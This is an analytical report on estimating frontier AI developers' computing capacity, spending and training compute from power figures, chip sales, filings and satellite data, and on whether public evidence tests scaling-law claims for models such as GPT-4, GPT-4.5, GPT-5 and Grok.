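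The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000, and the price and the year-end spending rate contribute about equally to its width. Anthropic probably paid less than the market price because it had long contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, but its bill may have covered more than chip time.

The power method is simpler when a company has published its power capacity. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

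An actual H100 needs more power than that, about 1,275 watts including its share of the server. Epoch AI's fleet model adds roughly 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but can do the work of 2.53 H100s, so it needs only about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. This implies a ratio of about three chips of the H100's generation to every two Blackwells by the end of 2025, or 1,060 watts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's remaining older, less efficient chips help raise the average to about 1.1 kilowatts.

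This ratio applies only to one fleet at one time. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.6 in 2024. Applying the 2025 ratio to the 2023 fleet would overstate its computing capacity by more than three-quarters.

When a power figure covers an entire site, outsiders must also assume how much of it goes to cooling and electrical losses. In its database of models, Epoch AI assumes that these added 8% to the power used by computing equipment in 2025, based on Google's efficiency figures. In the AI data centres it tracks, they add 20–50%. A one-gigawatt site could therefore have about 670 to 930 megawatts for computing.

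Epoch AI could use both methods to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity. Reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 implied 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, within 6% of the power-based estimate. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI published them directly, whereas the spending method requires a guess about how quickly the bill rose during each year. The agreement for 2025 is still useful evidence because the two methods use different inputs.

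### Satellite images and permits

Satellite images show when a company finishes a data-centre building and installs cooling and electrical equipment. Permits can add details such as the capacity of on-site generators. Analysts use this evidence to estimate how much power the site can supply to chips, and then use that figure to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI uses images and permits to track the location, power capacity and construction dates of AI data centres.

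Images can't show whether the chips inside are running. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 110,000 Nvidia GPUs online by October 2025 and a second group of 110,000 online by April 2026. Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that any of the second group was running on 31 December 2025. That group is equivalent to about 278,000 H100s, so the date it came online makes a large difference to estimates of SpaceXAI's year-end fleet.

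It can also be unclear who uses a site. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and treats them as Anthropic's because Amazon reportedly built the campus for Anthropic. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000. At least one industry analyst says Anthropic also uses that site, but Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic is the only user.

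### Why estimates from benchmark scores are circular

If a developer publishes almost nothing about a model's training, outsiders can still test the model. Epoch AI describes a way to infer training compute from the results:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the new model's score, and read off the compute.
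4. Combine the results, and check them by leaving out some scores and repeating the calculation.
5. Adjust for anything else known about the developer's computing resources.

The main weakness is that a model can score well for reasons other than compute, such as better data. Epoch AI reduces the resulting error by fitting the curves to models with similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. But someone still has to judge how efficient the new model is, which is difficult when its training is secret.

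These estimates cause a worse problem if researchers then use them to study how compute affects scores. Suppose the known models score 70% on a benchmark when trained with 10^25 FLOP, and the fitted curve reaches 80% at 10^26. A new model scores 80%, so the method assigns it 10^26 FLOP, but the developer actually used 10^25 FLOP and gained the extra ten points from better data. On a chart of compute against scores, the new model lies on the curve because the researcher used the curve to place it there. It looks like further evidence that compute raises scores, and the chart doesn't show the effect of the better data.

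Adding more models in this way would make the relationship look stronger without providing any new evidence. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude such estimates from any analysis of compute and benchmark scores, and records the method behind each estimate so they can. The estimates are less of a problem for other questions, such as roughly how many models have passed a legal compute threshold.

### Epoch AI's databases

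Epoch AI's database of models covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems since 1950. It includes their training compute, parameters, dataset size, hardware and cost where Epoch AI can find or estimate them. Each entry also has a confidence grade, which Epoch AI's *Changelog* has defined as a 90% interval since June 2024:

- **Confident**: the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, in either direction
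- **Likely**: within a factor of 10
- **Speculative**: within a factor of about 31

Each model gets one grade for its compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the most uncertain of the three. A chip-based estimate is usually still graded Confident if only the utilisation is unknown. GPT-4 is graded Speculative because Epoch AI had to estimate its hardware and training time from second-hand reports. The top of a Speculative interval is nearly 1,000 times the bottom. Frontier training compute would take more than four years to grow that much at the fivefold annual rate Epoch AI estimates.

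Three other databases track chips from their sellers to the developers that use them. The database of chip sales, described in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, draws on financial reports and company disclosures and was last updated on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses these data to report that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power was equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice what Broadcom shipped in the second quarter. The database of chip owners estimates which companies hold the world's chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The database of chip users estimates how much of this capacity each frontier developer had available.

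Each step of an estimate requires new assumptions, such as how long chips take to install after they are sold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. The delay also changes over time. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 systems for months.

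An error in the sales figures can also carry over into the estimates of owners and users. Two of these databases may agree only because they share the same data.

### Five developers in December 2025

The table gives the estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026 for the computing capacity of five developers, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
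|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, multiplied by an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, multiplied by an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's statements about its chips |

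OpenAI has the highest median, but its interval overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's, so either could have had more. For SpaceXAI, the Epoch AI documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, with an upper limit of 787,000.

The top of Google DeepMind's interval is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.7 times for OpenAI's. OpenAI has published its fleet's power capacity, but Google has never said how many of its chips DeepMind gets, so Epoch AI had to estimate DeepMind's capacity in several steps.

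Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents and that 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes chips rented to customers such as Anthropic and much of the capacity that runs Gemini for businesses, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's. Epoch AI therefore had to guess DeepMind's share of each half. It chose about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which comes to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

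These shares are very uncertain, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Even if Google published the exact number of chips it was running, the high estimate for DeepMind would still be about twice the low one.

The available evidence on DeepMind's share is also inconsistent. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of Google's compute. If the cloud business used half, only about 10% would be left for the consumer version of Gemini and every other internal use of AI, including search, advertising and YouTube. Epoch AI points out this conflict and notes that Google didn't specify whether its "half" refers to power, money or computing capacity.

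Meta's interval is wide for the same reason. Epoch AI assumes that its AI laboratory got between 33% and 80% of Meta's chips in operation, and calls this range "pretty rough".

Estimates of Anthropic's compute depend more on total power than on the type of chip. Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest ones, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many Anthropic uses. But when Epoch AI raised Trainium2's assumed share of the fleet's power from 20% to 80%, the median estimate fell by only 15%.

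### How do the estimates compare with later disclosures?

No one outside the companies can check Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for GPT-4 or Grok 4, because neither OpenAI nor xAI has published the figures. Outsiders can check estimates of spending better, by comparing them with company filings.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion. Anthropic's S-1 reportedly gives $7.33 billion, about 8% more, which is well within the 20% margin of error that Epoch AI allows for this figure in its fleet model. The estimate also fits the longer trend, since fourfold annual growth from You's figure of $433 million for 2023 would give about $6.9 billion in 2025.

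The two figures don't cover quite the same things. Epoch AI added $4.1 billion for training to $2.7 billion for inference. It derived the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which imply that delivering its products cost $2.7 billion. That cost could include customer support or payment fees as well as compute. EconoTimes gives the S-1 category as "compute and infrastructure", which may include equipment or services that Epoch AI's sources left out. Errors in opposite directions could have made the match look closer than it was.

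The test was also fairly easy, because The Information had obtained the training cost and gross margin from Anthropic's own projections in December 2025, when the year was almost over. The result is better evidence that the leaked projections were accurate than that outsiders can estimate a company's spending without a leak.

Press reports also came close for 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic would raise its compute spending from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The figures in the S-1 are about $3.3 billion and $5.6 billion.

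OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion is close to the nearly $17 billion it paid Microsoft in 2025, according to its leaked accounts. But this comparison is a weak test, because those payments may not match its compute costs.

SpaceX's disclosures can be used to check how Epoch AI converts chip counts into power. Epoch AI counts about 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 220,000 at Colossus 2 by April 2026. These GPUs would need about 0.83 gigawatts, based on its estimates of power per chip. SpaceX reported about 1.0 gigawatt of compute capacity at the end of March. Cooling and electrical losses of 20% would explain the difference if SpaceX's figure includes them. If it doesn't, Epoch AI's result is about 17% too low. Epoch AI took many of the chip counts from SpaceX's own statements, so the comparison does little to test the accuracy of satellite images.

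Checking estimates against other disclosures can only rule out impossible ones. Amazon says it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which Epoch AI calculates would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If these chips accounted for half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic was using around 58% of them. That is plausible, since Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for the chips. A result above 100% would have meant at least one figure was wrong.

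Epoch AI has also corrected what it counts. In May it suggested that Anthropic's total would be roughly 25% higher if it included the computing that cloud companies use to run Claude for their own customers. By September it had concluded that Anthropic pays for this computing itself, so the estimate already included it. It also concluded that this computing made up only about 10% of the total.

Estimates that depend on industry averages can be much further off. For example, Strubell and colleagues' 2019 emissions estimate was 88 times Google's later figure.

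## How much of a developer's compute goes into training the model it releases?

The final training run usually takes a small part of a developer's compute. At the three companies with usable figures, it accounted for roughly 10–23% of spending on R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, data generation and models the companies never released. Serving customers takes more compute on top of that, so a growing compute bill or chip fleet is weak evidence that training runs are growing.

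### Why a bigger fleet need not mean a bigger run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet had about 4.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. Over the same period, R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell from about 74% to about half. If those shares applied to the year-end fleets, R&D's computing power only about tripled. OpenAI could have used that power for one training run three times as large, three runs of the old size, or more experiments. A new model's final training run can even be smaller than its predecessor's, as may have happened when GPT-5 followed GPT-4.5.

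A fleet can also grow entirely because of inference. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, runs its models for customers on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Counting those chips in Z.ai's fleet would provide no information about its training runs.

Spending labelled "training" also gives little indication of how much compute went into a released model. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, spent $296.9 million on R&D in the first half of 2026, up from $124.3 million a year earlier. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to cloud services for "training activities" as the company updated its models more often. MiniMax's earlier offering documents define these activities to include testing new model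 designs, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes as well as training. The increase could also have come from training more models of the same size rather than larger ones.

Total R&D expenses are broader still. Z.ai's rose 44.9% in 2025 to 3.18 billion yuan, or about $440 million. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes the increase to a larger research team, share-based pay and higher computing fees.

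### Estimates for three companies

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on R&D compute. The table gives the results.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Stated period | Source of spending figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 2024 | Press reports of investor documents |
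| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | October 2024 to September 2025 | Hong Kong offering documents |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | July 2024 to June 2025 | Hong Kong offering documents |

The OpenAI estimate comes from earlier work by Epoch AI, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The figures for the last quarter of that year were therefore projections. The 2024 figures included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, which brought R&D compute to $5 billion. If OpenAI had used three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall to 8%.

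Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025 cost roughly $500 million in total. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed OpenAI trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour) give a cost of about $390 million, so most of the total depends on the estimate for this one model. Using all the low values gives $130 million and all the high values $1.2 billion, although either combination is unlikely.

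For most of the Chinese companies' models, Denain and Wu started with an estimate of training compute and converted it into dollars:

**Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

They assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. These two ranges alone make the highest cost almost five times the lowest. For models trained with 8-bit numbers, such as DeepSeek-V3, they used a higher peak speed of 1,513 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, the formula would give a cost of $2.6 million to $12.1 million for DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. DeepSeek's own figure, which also uses an assumed price, was $5.3 million.

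MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in January 2026, before they had accounts for all of 2025. Denain and Wu therefore used the latest 12 months of accounts available and matched them with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for training before it releases the model. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending with its 2025 models. The three-month delay is a rule of thumb, and moving one expensive model into or out of the period could change a small company's share considerably.

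The spending figures don't quite fit the stated periods. MiniMax reported spending $140.6 million in calendar year 2024, which matches the $141 million in the table, but its spending from October 2024 to September 2025 totaled about $180 million. Denain and Wu probably used the larger figure, because they estimate that one $18 million model accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute. That implies a training total of around $45 million, which is 25% of $180 million but 32% of $141 million. If they used $141 million, the corrected share would be about 18%.

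Z.ai's figure of $216 million has a similar problem. Epoch AI elsewhere puts Z.ai's R&D compute spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the previous six months. The $216 million may also be a calendar-year figure. It covers only the computing that Z.ai bought from other companies for R&D, so including Z.ai's own equipment would increase total R&D spending and reduce the share spent on final runs.

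All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computation, because they usually keep chips busier than experiments do. For example, if final runs took 10% of spending and achieved 30% utilisation, while everything else achieved 15% at the same price per chip-hour, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

The shares also exclude the cost of serving customers. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to the same press reports, so final runs accounted for about 7% of its total compute spending.

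### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company behind the frontier can learn from published papers, rumours and competitors' models which methods work, so it should be able to skip some experiments and spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share.

MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is too low because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's experiments, which Denain and Wu could not remove.

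Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying leading companies has not eliminated the cost of experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. It adds that leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers release open models. Even so, followers may need far fewer experiments than leaders.

The shares cannot settle this, even if they are accurate. In Denain and Wu's figures, Z.ai spent about $190 million on R&D compute outside final runs, compared with $4.5 billion at OpenAI. A follower that needs one-tenth as many experiments and trains models at one-tenth of the cost would have the same share as the leader. A better test would compare how much each company spent to reach the same capability. Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of being behind from other differences, such as MiniMax's work on video.

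### What counts as training?

Denain and Wu include both pre-training and later training of the released model in the total. If a developer releases a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu count the base model's training once. Other reasonable choices can change the total considerably.

For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning added between 1% and 30% to the compute used to train the base model. It can add a larger percentage to the cost, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At 10% utilisation, a reinforcement learning phase with 30% of the FLOP of pre-training would cost 90% as much as pre-training at 30% utilisation.

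Denain and Wu treat synthetic data generation as R&D outside the final training run, while the European Commission's guidelines include it in training compute. Data generation can be hard to separate from experiments. Z.ai, for example, collects records of AI agents working through long tasks, including tasks in which models interact with each other, then filters the records and uses them in further training. The same computation could be an experiment on one model and a source of training data for the next.

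**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and Claude had 500 billion active parameters (both figures are invented), generating them would have taken about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. MiniMax's total would not include the R&D compute Anthropic used to make Claude's answers good enough to copy.

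Z.ai's GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with the same architecture and number of parameters. Z.ai says the only difference is one month of additional post-training, mainly reinforcement learning on long tasks. The compute for GLM-5.3 could therefore mean the compute used in that month or all the compute used since the base model's training began. Adding the full totals for both models would count their shared training twice. Z.ai also budgets compute separately for "mid-training", which comes between pre-training and post-training, so a figure for pre-training alone would leave it out.

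Epoch AI counts a full-scale run as final only if the developer releases the resulting model, and it also excludes the smaller preparatory runs that OpenAI used to test its plans. If OpenAI had abandoned a run in 2024 that was as expensive as GPT-4.5's, including it would raise large training runs' share of spending from 9.6% to about 17% without changing the total.

The table below combines these choices for a hypothetical model whose pre-training takes 100 units of compute. A quarter of its training tokens are synthetic. A model twice its size generated them, and the developer discarded half of that model's output.

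| Computation included | Units added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30 | 130 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 33 | 163 |
| An earlier run, abandoned halfway | 50 | 213 |
| Training the larger model on the same number of tokens | 200 | 413 |

If the developer had already released the base model, it could also report only the 30 units of new reinforcement learning. The highest total is almost 14 times that figure, although both are for the same released model.

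### An illustration: from a known fleet to an unknown run

Suppose a developer has 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and uses some of them for one training run in 16-bit arithmetic. The shares, durations and utilisation in this example are assumptions, not estimates of a real model.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fleet | 10% | 25% |
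| H100-equivalents | 174,000 | 435,000 |
| Duration | 60 days | 120 days |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% |
| Training compute | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

The high case is nearly seven times the low one, even though both assume the same fleet size. The run could have used from about half to more than three times the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Using the 90% interval for OpenAI's fleet instead of the median would make the high case nearly twelve times the low one.

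These assumptions are not extreme. Over a year, the run would take 1.6–8.2% of the fleet's available chip time. If half of that time went to R&D, the run would take 3–16% of R&D chip time, a range that includes OpenAI's estimated 9.6% for all its final runs in 2024.

The developer could also double its fleet and halve the training run's share of it, which would leave the run unchanged. Most of the uncertainty comes from the run's share of the fleet and its duration, which the developer knows and could publish. If it published both, an outsider would have to guess only the utilisation, and the highest estimate would be just a third above the lowest.

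## Can the public record show whether scaling trends were tested?

Developers and critics often cite a new model as evidence that scaling works or has stopped working. To test such a claim, an outsider needs a prediction made before the result was known, a training run of known size, and an outcome on the same measure as the prediction. If the prediction comes afterwards, almost any result can count as a success or a failure. If the size of the run is unknown, outsiders cannot tell how much extra compute produced the result.

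People also use "scaling" for at least three different claims, which need different evidence:

- Loss follows a scaling law. Testing this takes a predicted loss, and the loss that the finished model reached on the same text.
- Larger runs bring useful capabilities. Testing this takes predicted results on tasks that people care about.
- Developers kept enlarging their runs on trend. Testing this takes only the training compute of successive models.

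Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model's loss can fall exactly as predicted while its users notice little improvement.

### GPT-4's predicted loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known test of a scaling law on a frontier model. OpenAI fitted this formula to smaller models that it had trained in the same way, with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

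**L(C) = aC^b + c**

L is the loss, C is training compute, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using partial results. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

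*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the graph covers about ten orders of magnitude of compute. However, OpenAI rescaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Rescaling changes a but not b or c, so readers can still see how quickly the loss fell, but not how efficient OpenAI was. A rival that reached every loss on the curve with half as much compute would produce an identical graph if it also set the compute of its own final run to 1.

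Outsiders can convert the curve to FLOP only by relying on a leak. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second and 30–40% utilisation, that comes to 1.8–2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest of the small runs would then have used around 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

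OpenAI also predicted a useful capability, GPT-4's ability to solve the short Python programming problems in HumanEval. Before training finished, it recorded the share of problems it expected GPT-4 to solve, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI published a graph for one group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that the other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

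On another task, Hindsight Neglect, the larger of OpenAI's smaller models had done worse, but GPT-4 did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

This is good evidence that loss followed a scaling law up to GPT-4. Its main weakness is that readers have to trust OpenAI about when it made the predictions, and a company can choose to publish only the ones that succeed. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large runs, and hoped other developers would too.

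A correct loss prediction is also not enough to predict what a model will be able to do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that loss predicts performance, but that on some tasks performance starts to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold. A developer could therefore watch the loss fall as predicted for a long time and see no progress on such a task.

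### The reports of diminishing returns in late 2024

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all seeing diminishing returns from larger models. NDTV republished the article as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Unnamed people familiar with the work said that OpenAI's new model, Orion, had not performed as well as the company wanted and was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. They also said that Google's next Gemini was falling short of expectations. According to them, Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

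The remark about Opus comes closest to describing a failed test, because the expectation was tied to the model's size. But the article did not give the expected score, the actual score or the compute for any of the three models. Two of the sources partly blamed Orion's weak coding on a shortage of code to train on, which could hold a model back however much compute its developer had.

The companies disputed the more pessimistic readings. An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, that the company had seen no signs of deviation from scaling laws, and Sam Altman of OpenAI posted that "there is no wall". The researcher Gary Marcus concluded that developers had hit a wall. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, telling Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

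Most of these people had something at stake. Booth points out that Anthropic's business depended on continued progress, while Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if size mattered less. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, suggested a simpler explanation, that their expectations had been extremely high.

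Both sides could have been right, because a scaling law predicts diminishing returns. Most published studies that fit a simple power law find that loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules*. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. The next 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute and is slightly smaller in absolute terms. A company could find this disappointing even if its models followed the law perfectly. A loss above the predicted curve would be evidence against the law, but neither side published any losses.

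### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model and credits more compute and data, along with improvements to the model's design and training. The post has benchmark scores but no FLOP total or predicted scores.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview that OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models, that GPT-4.5 was the point at the "next order of magnitude", and that returns had not declined (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). If so, OpenAI ran a proper test and the model passed. But OpenAI published neither the projection nor the measure it used, so this is an executive's description of a test, given on the day the model launched.

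It is also unclear what grew tenfold. Chen described an order of magnitude in compute "and in efficiency improvements", which could mean that the increase combined the two. If better methods accounted for a factor of three, OpenAI would have needed only 3.3 times as much compute. According to The Verge, OpenAI described the model in a document that leaked before the launch as improving on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times, then removed the passage.

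Outside estimates are too imprecise to confirm OpenAI's account. When Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost, it assumed chip counts and training times that imply between 9 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, at 30–40% utilisation. That is about 3 to 30 times the estimate for GPT-4 above. The middle of the range is close to tenfold, so OpenAI's account is plausible.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o but has not published the training compute of either model. GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 53.6% for GPT-4o. On a mathematics competition, it scored 36.7% against 9.3%. These are large gains, but o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, scored higher on both tests, with 79.7% and 87.3%.

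People drew opposite conclusions about scaling from the release of GPT-4.5. Chen saw it as proof that scaling could continue. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", noting that developers paid 15 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought the improvements were limited for ten times the training compute, according to Willison in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. Lockwood and Karpathy were judging the model's usefulness relative to its price or training compute, so their disappointment is weak evidence about its loss. Lockwood also quotes OpenAI staff who said that the loss remained predictable and that data had become a tighter limit than compute in some respects.

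tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, proposes checking GPT-4.5 from outside by estimating how performance rises with compute and then entering the model's own compute. One input is the assumption that compute grows a hundredfold from each numbered GPT to the next. That makes the method unsuitable for finding out whether OpenAI stayed on trend, because it assumes that OpenAI did.

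### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, again without publishing a compute total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that new reinforcement learning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could be matched for $22 million in total. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a better model quickly, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments.

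If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI did not try a larger run for GPT-5, so some commentators were wrong to take the model as confirmation that scaling was over. GPT-5's success shows that a smaller run could produce a better product, but it doesn't show what a larger run would have achieved with the same methods.

The public record offers some evidence on whether developers kept enlarging their training runs. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone to stay on trend. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. A company short of chips could therefore have fallen behind the trend while still expecting larger runs to be worthwhile.

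A chart of the largest models would show rapid growth in training compute over the two and a half years after GPT-4, but one limited to the best-performing models would show very little. The largest known runs had grown about fivefold a year, while Epoch AI notes that most of the best-performing models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its competitors.

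Epoch AI also publicly predicted in September 2025, a year before the result, that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 5

xAI, now SpaceXAI, has been more willing than its rivals to say how much larger each model is than the last, but it gives multiples rather than totals. Elon Musk said that training grew tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, for a hundredfold increase overall, according to R&D World. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" and smooth gains from "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". It does not specify whether the comparison is with all of Grok 3's training or only with earlier reinforcement learning.

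Epoch AI's estimates fit the narrower reading better. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 above 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, an increase of less than fivefold. If total compute grew tenfold, at least one of these estimates must be wrong. Some observers put xAI's largest run at 10^27 FLOP and others put it closer to 10^26, according to Transformer, which considers the higher figure dubious.

The "smooth" gains were on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. xAI charted accuracy during training, which is better evidence than a comparison between two finished models because more of the method stays constant. But xAI did not publish a forecast, so the result could not contradict one. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. Transformer adds that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better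 than smaller models such as GPT-5. That comparison is a poor test of scaling because the companies used different methods as well as different amounts of compute.

Grok 5 could have provided a better test because Musk made predictions long before its release. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, cites Musk's claim that Grok 5 would be the world's smartest AI on every measure. In November 2025 he gave its size as 6 trillion parameters, double that of the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that the company was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5. SpaceX confirmed in its May prospectus, in the passage Willison quotes, that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. In late 2025 the company planned to release the model in the first quarter of 2026,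 but it had not done so by early December.

Even after release, the parameter count alone will not show whether a model is on trend. At fivefold growth a year, a model on trend in December 2026 would have about ten times Grok 4's compute. If SpaceXAI increased active parameters and training tokens in the same proportion as total parameters, the 6-trillion-parameter model would need four times Grok 4's pre-training compute, well below the trend, and the 10-trillion-parameter model would need 11 times, slightly above it. Using more or less data could change either result.

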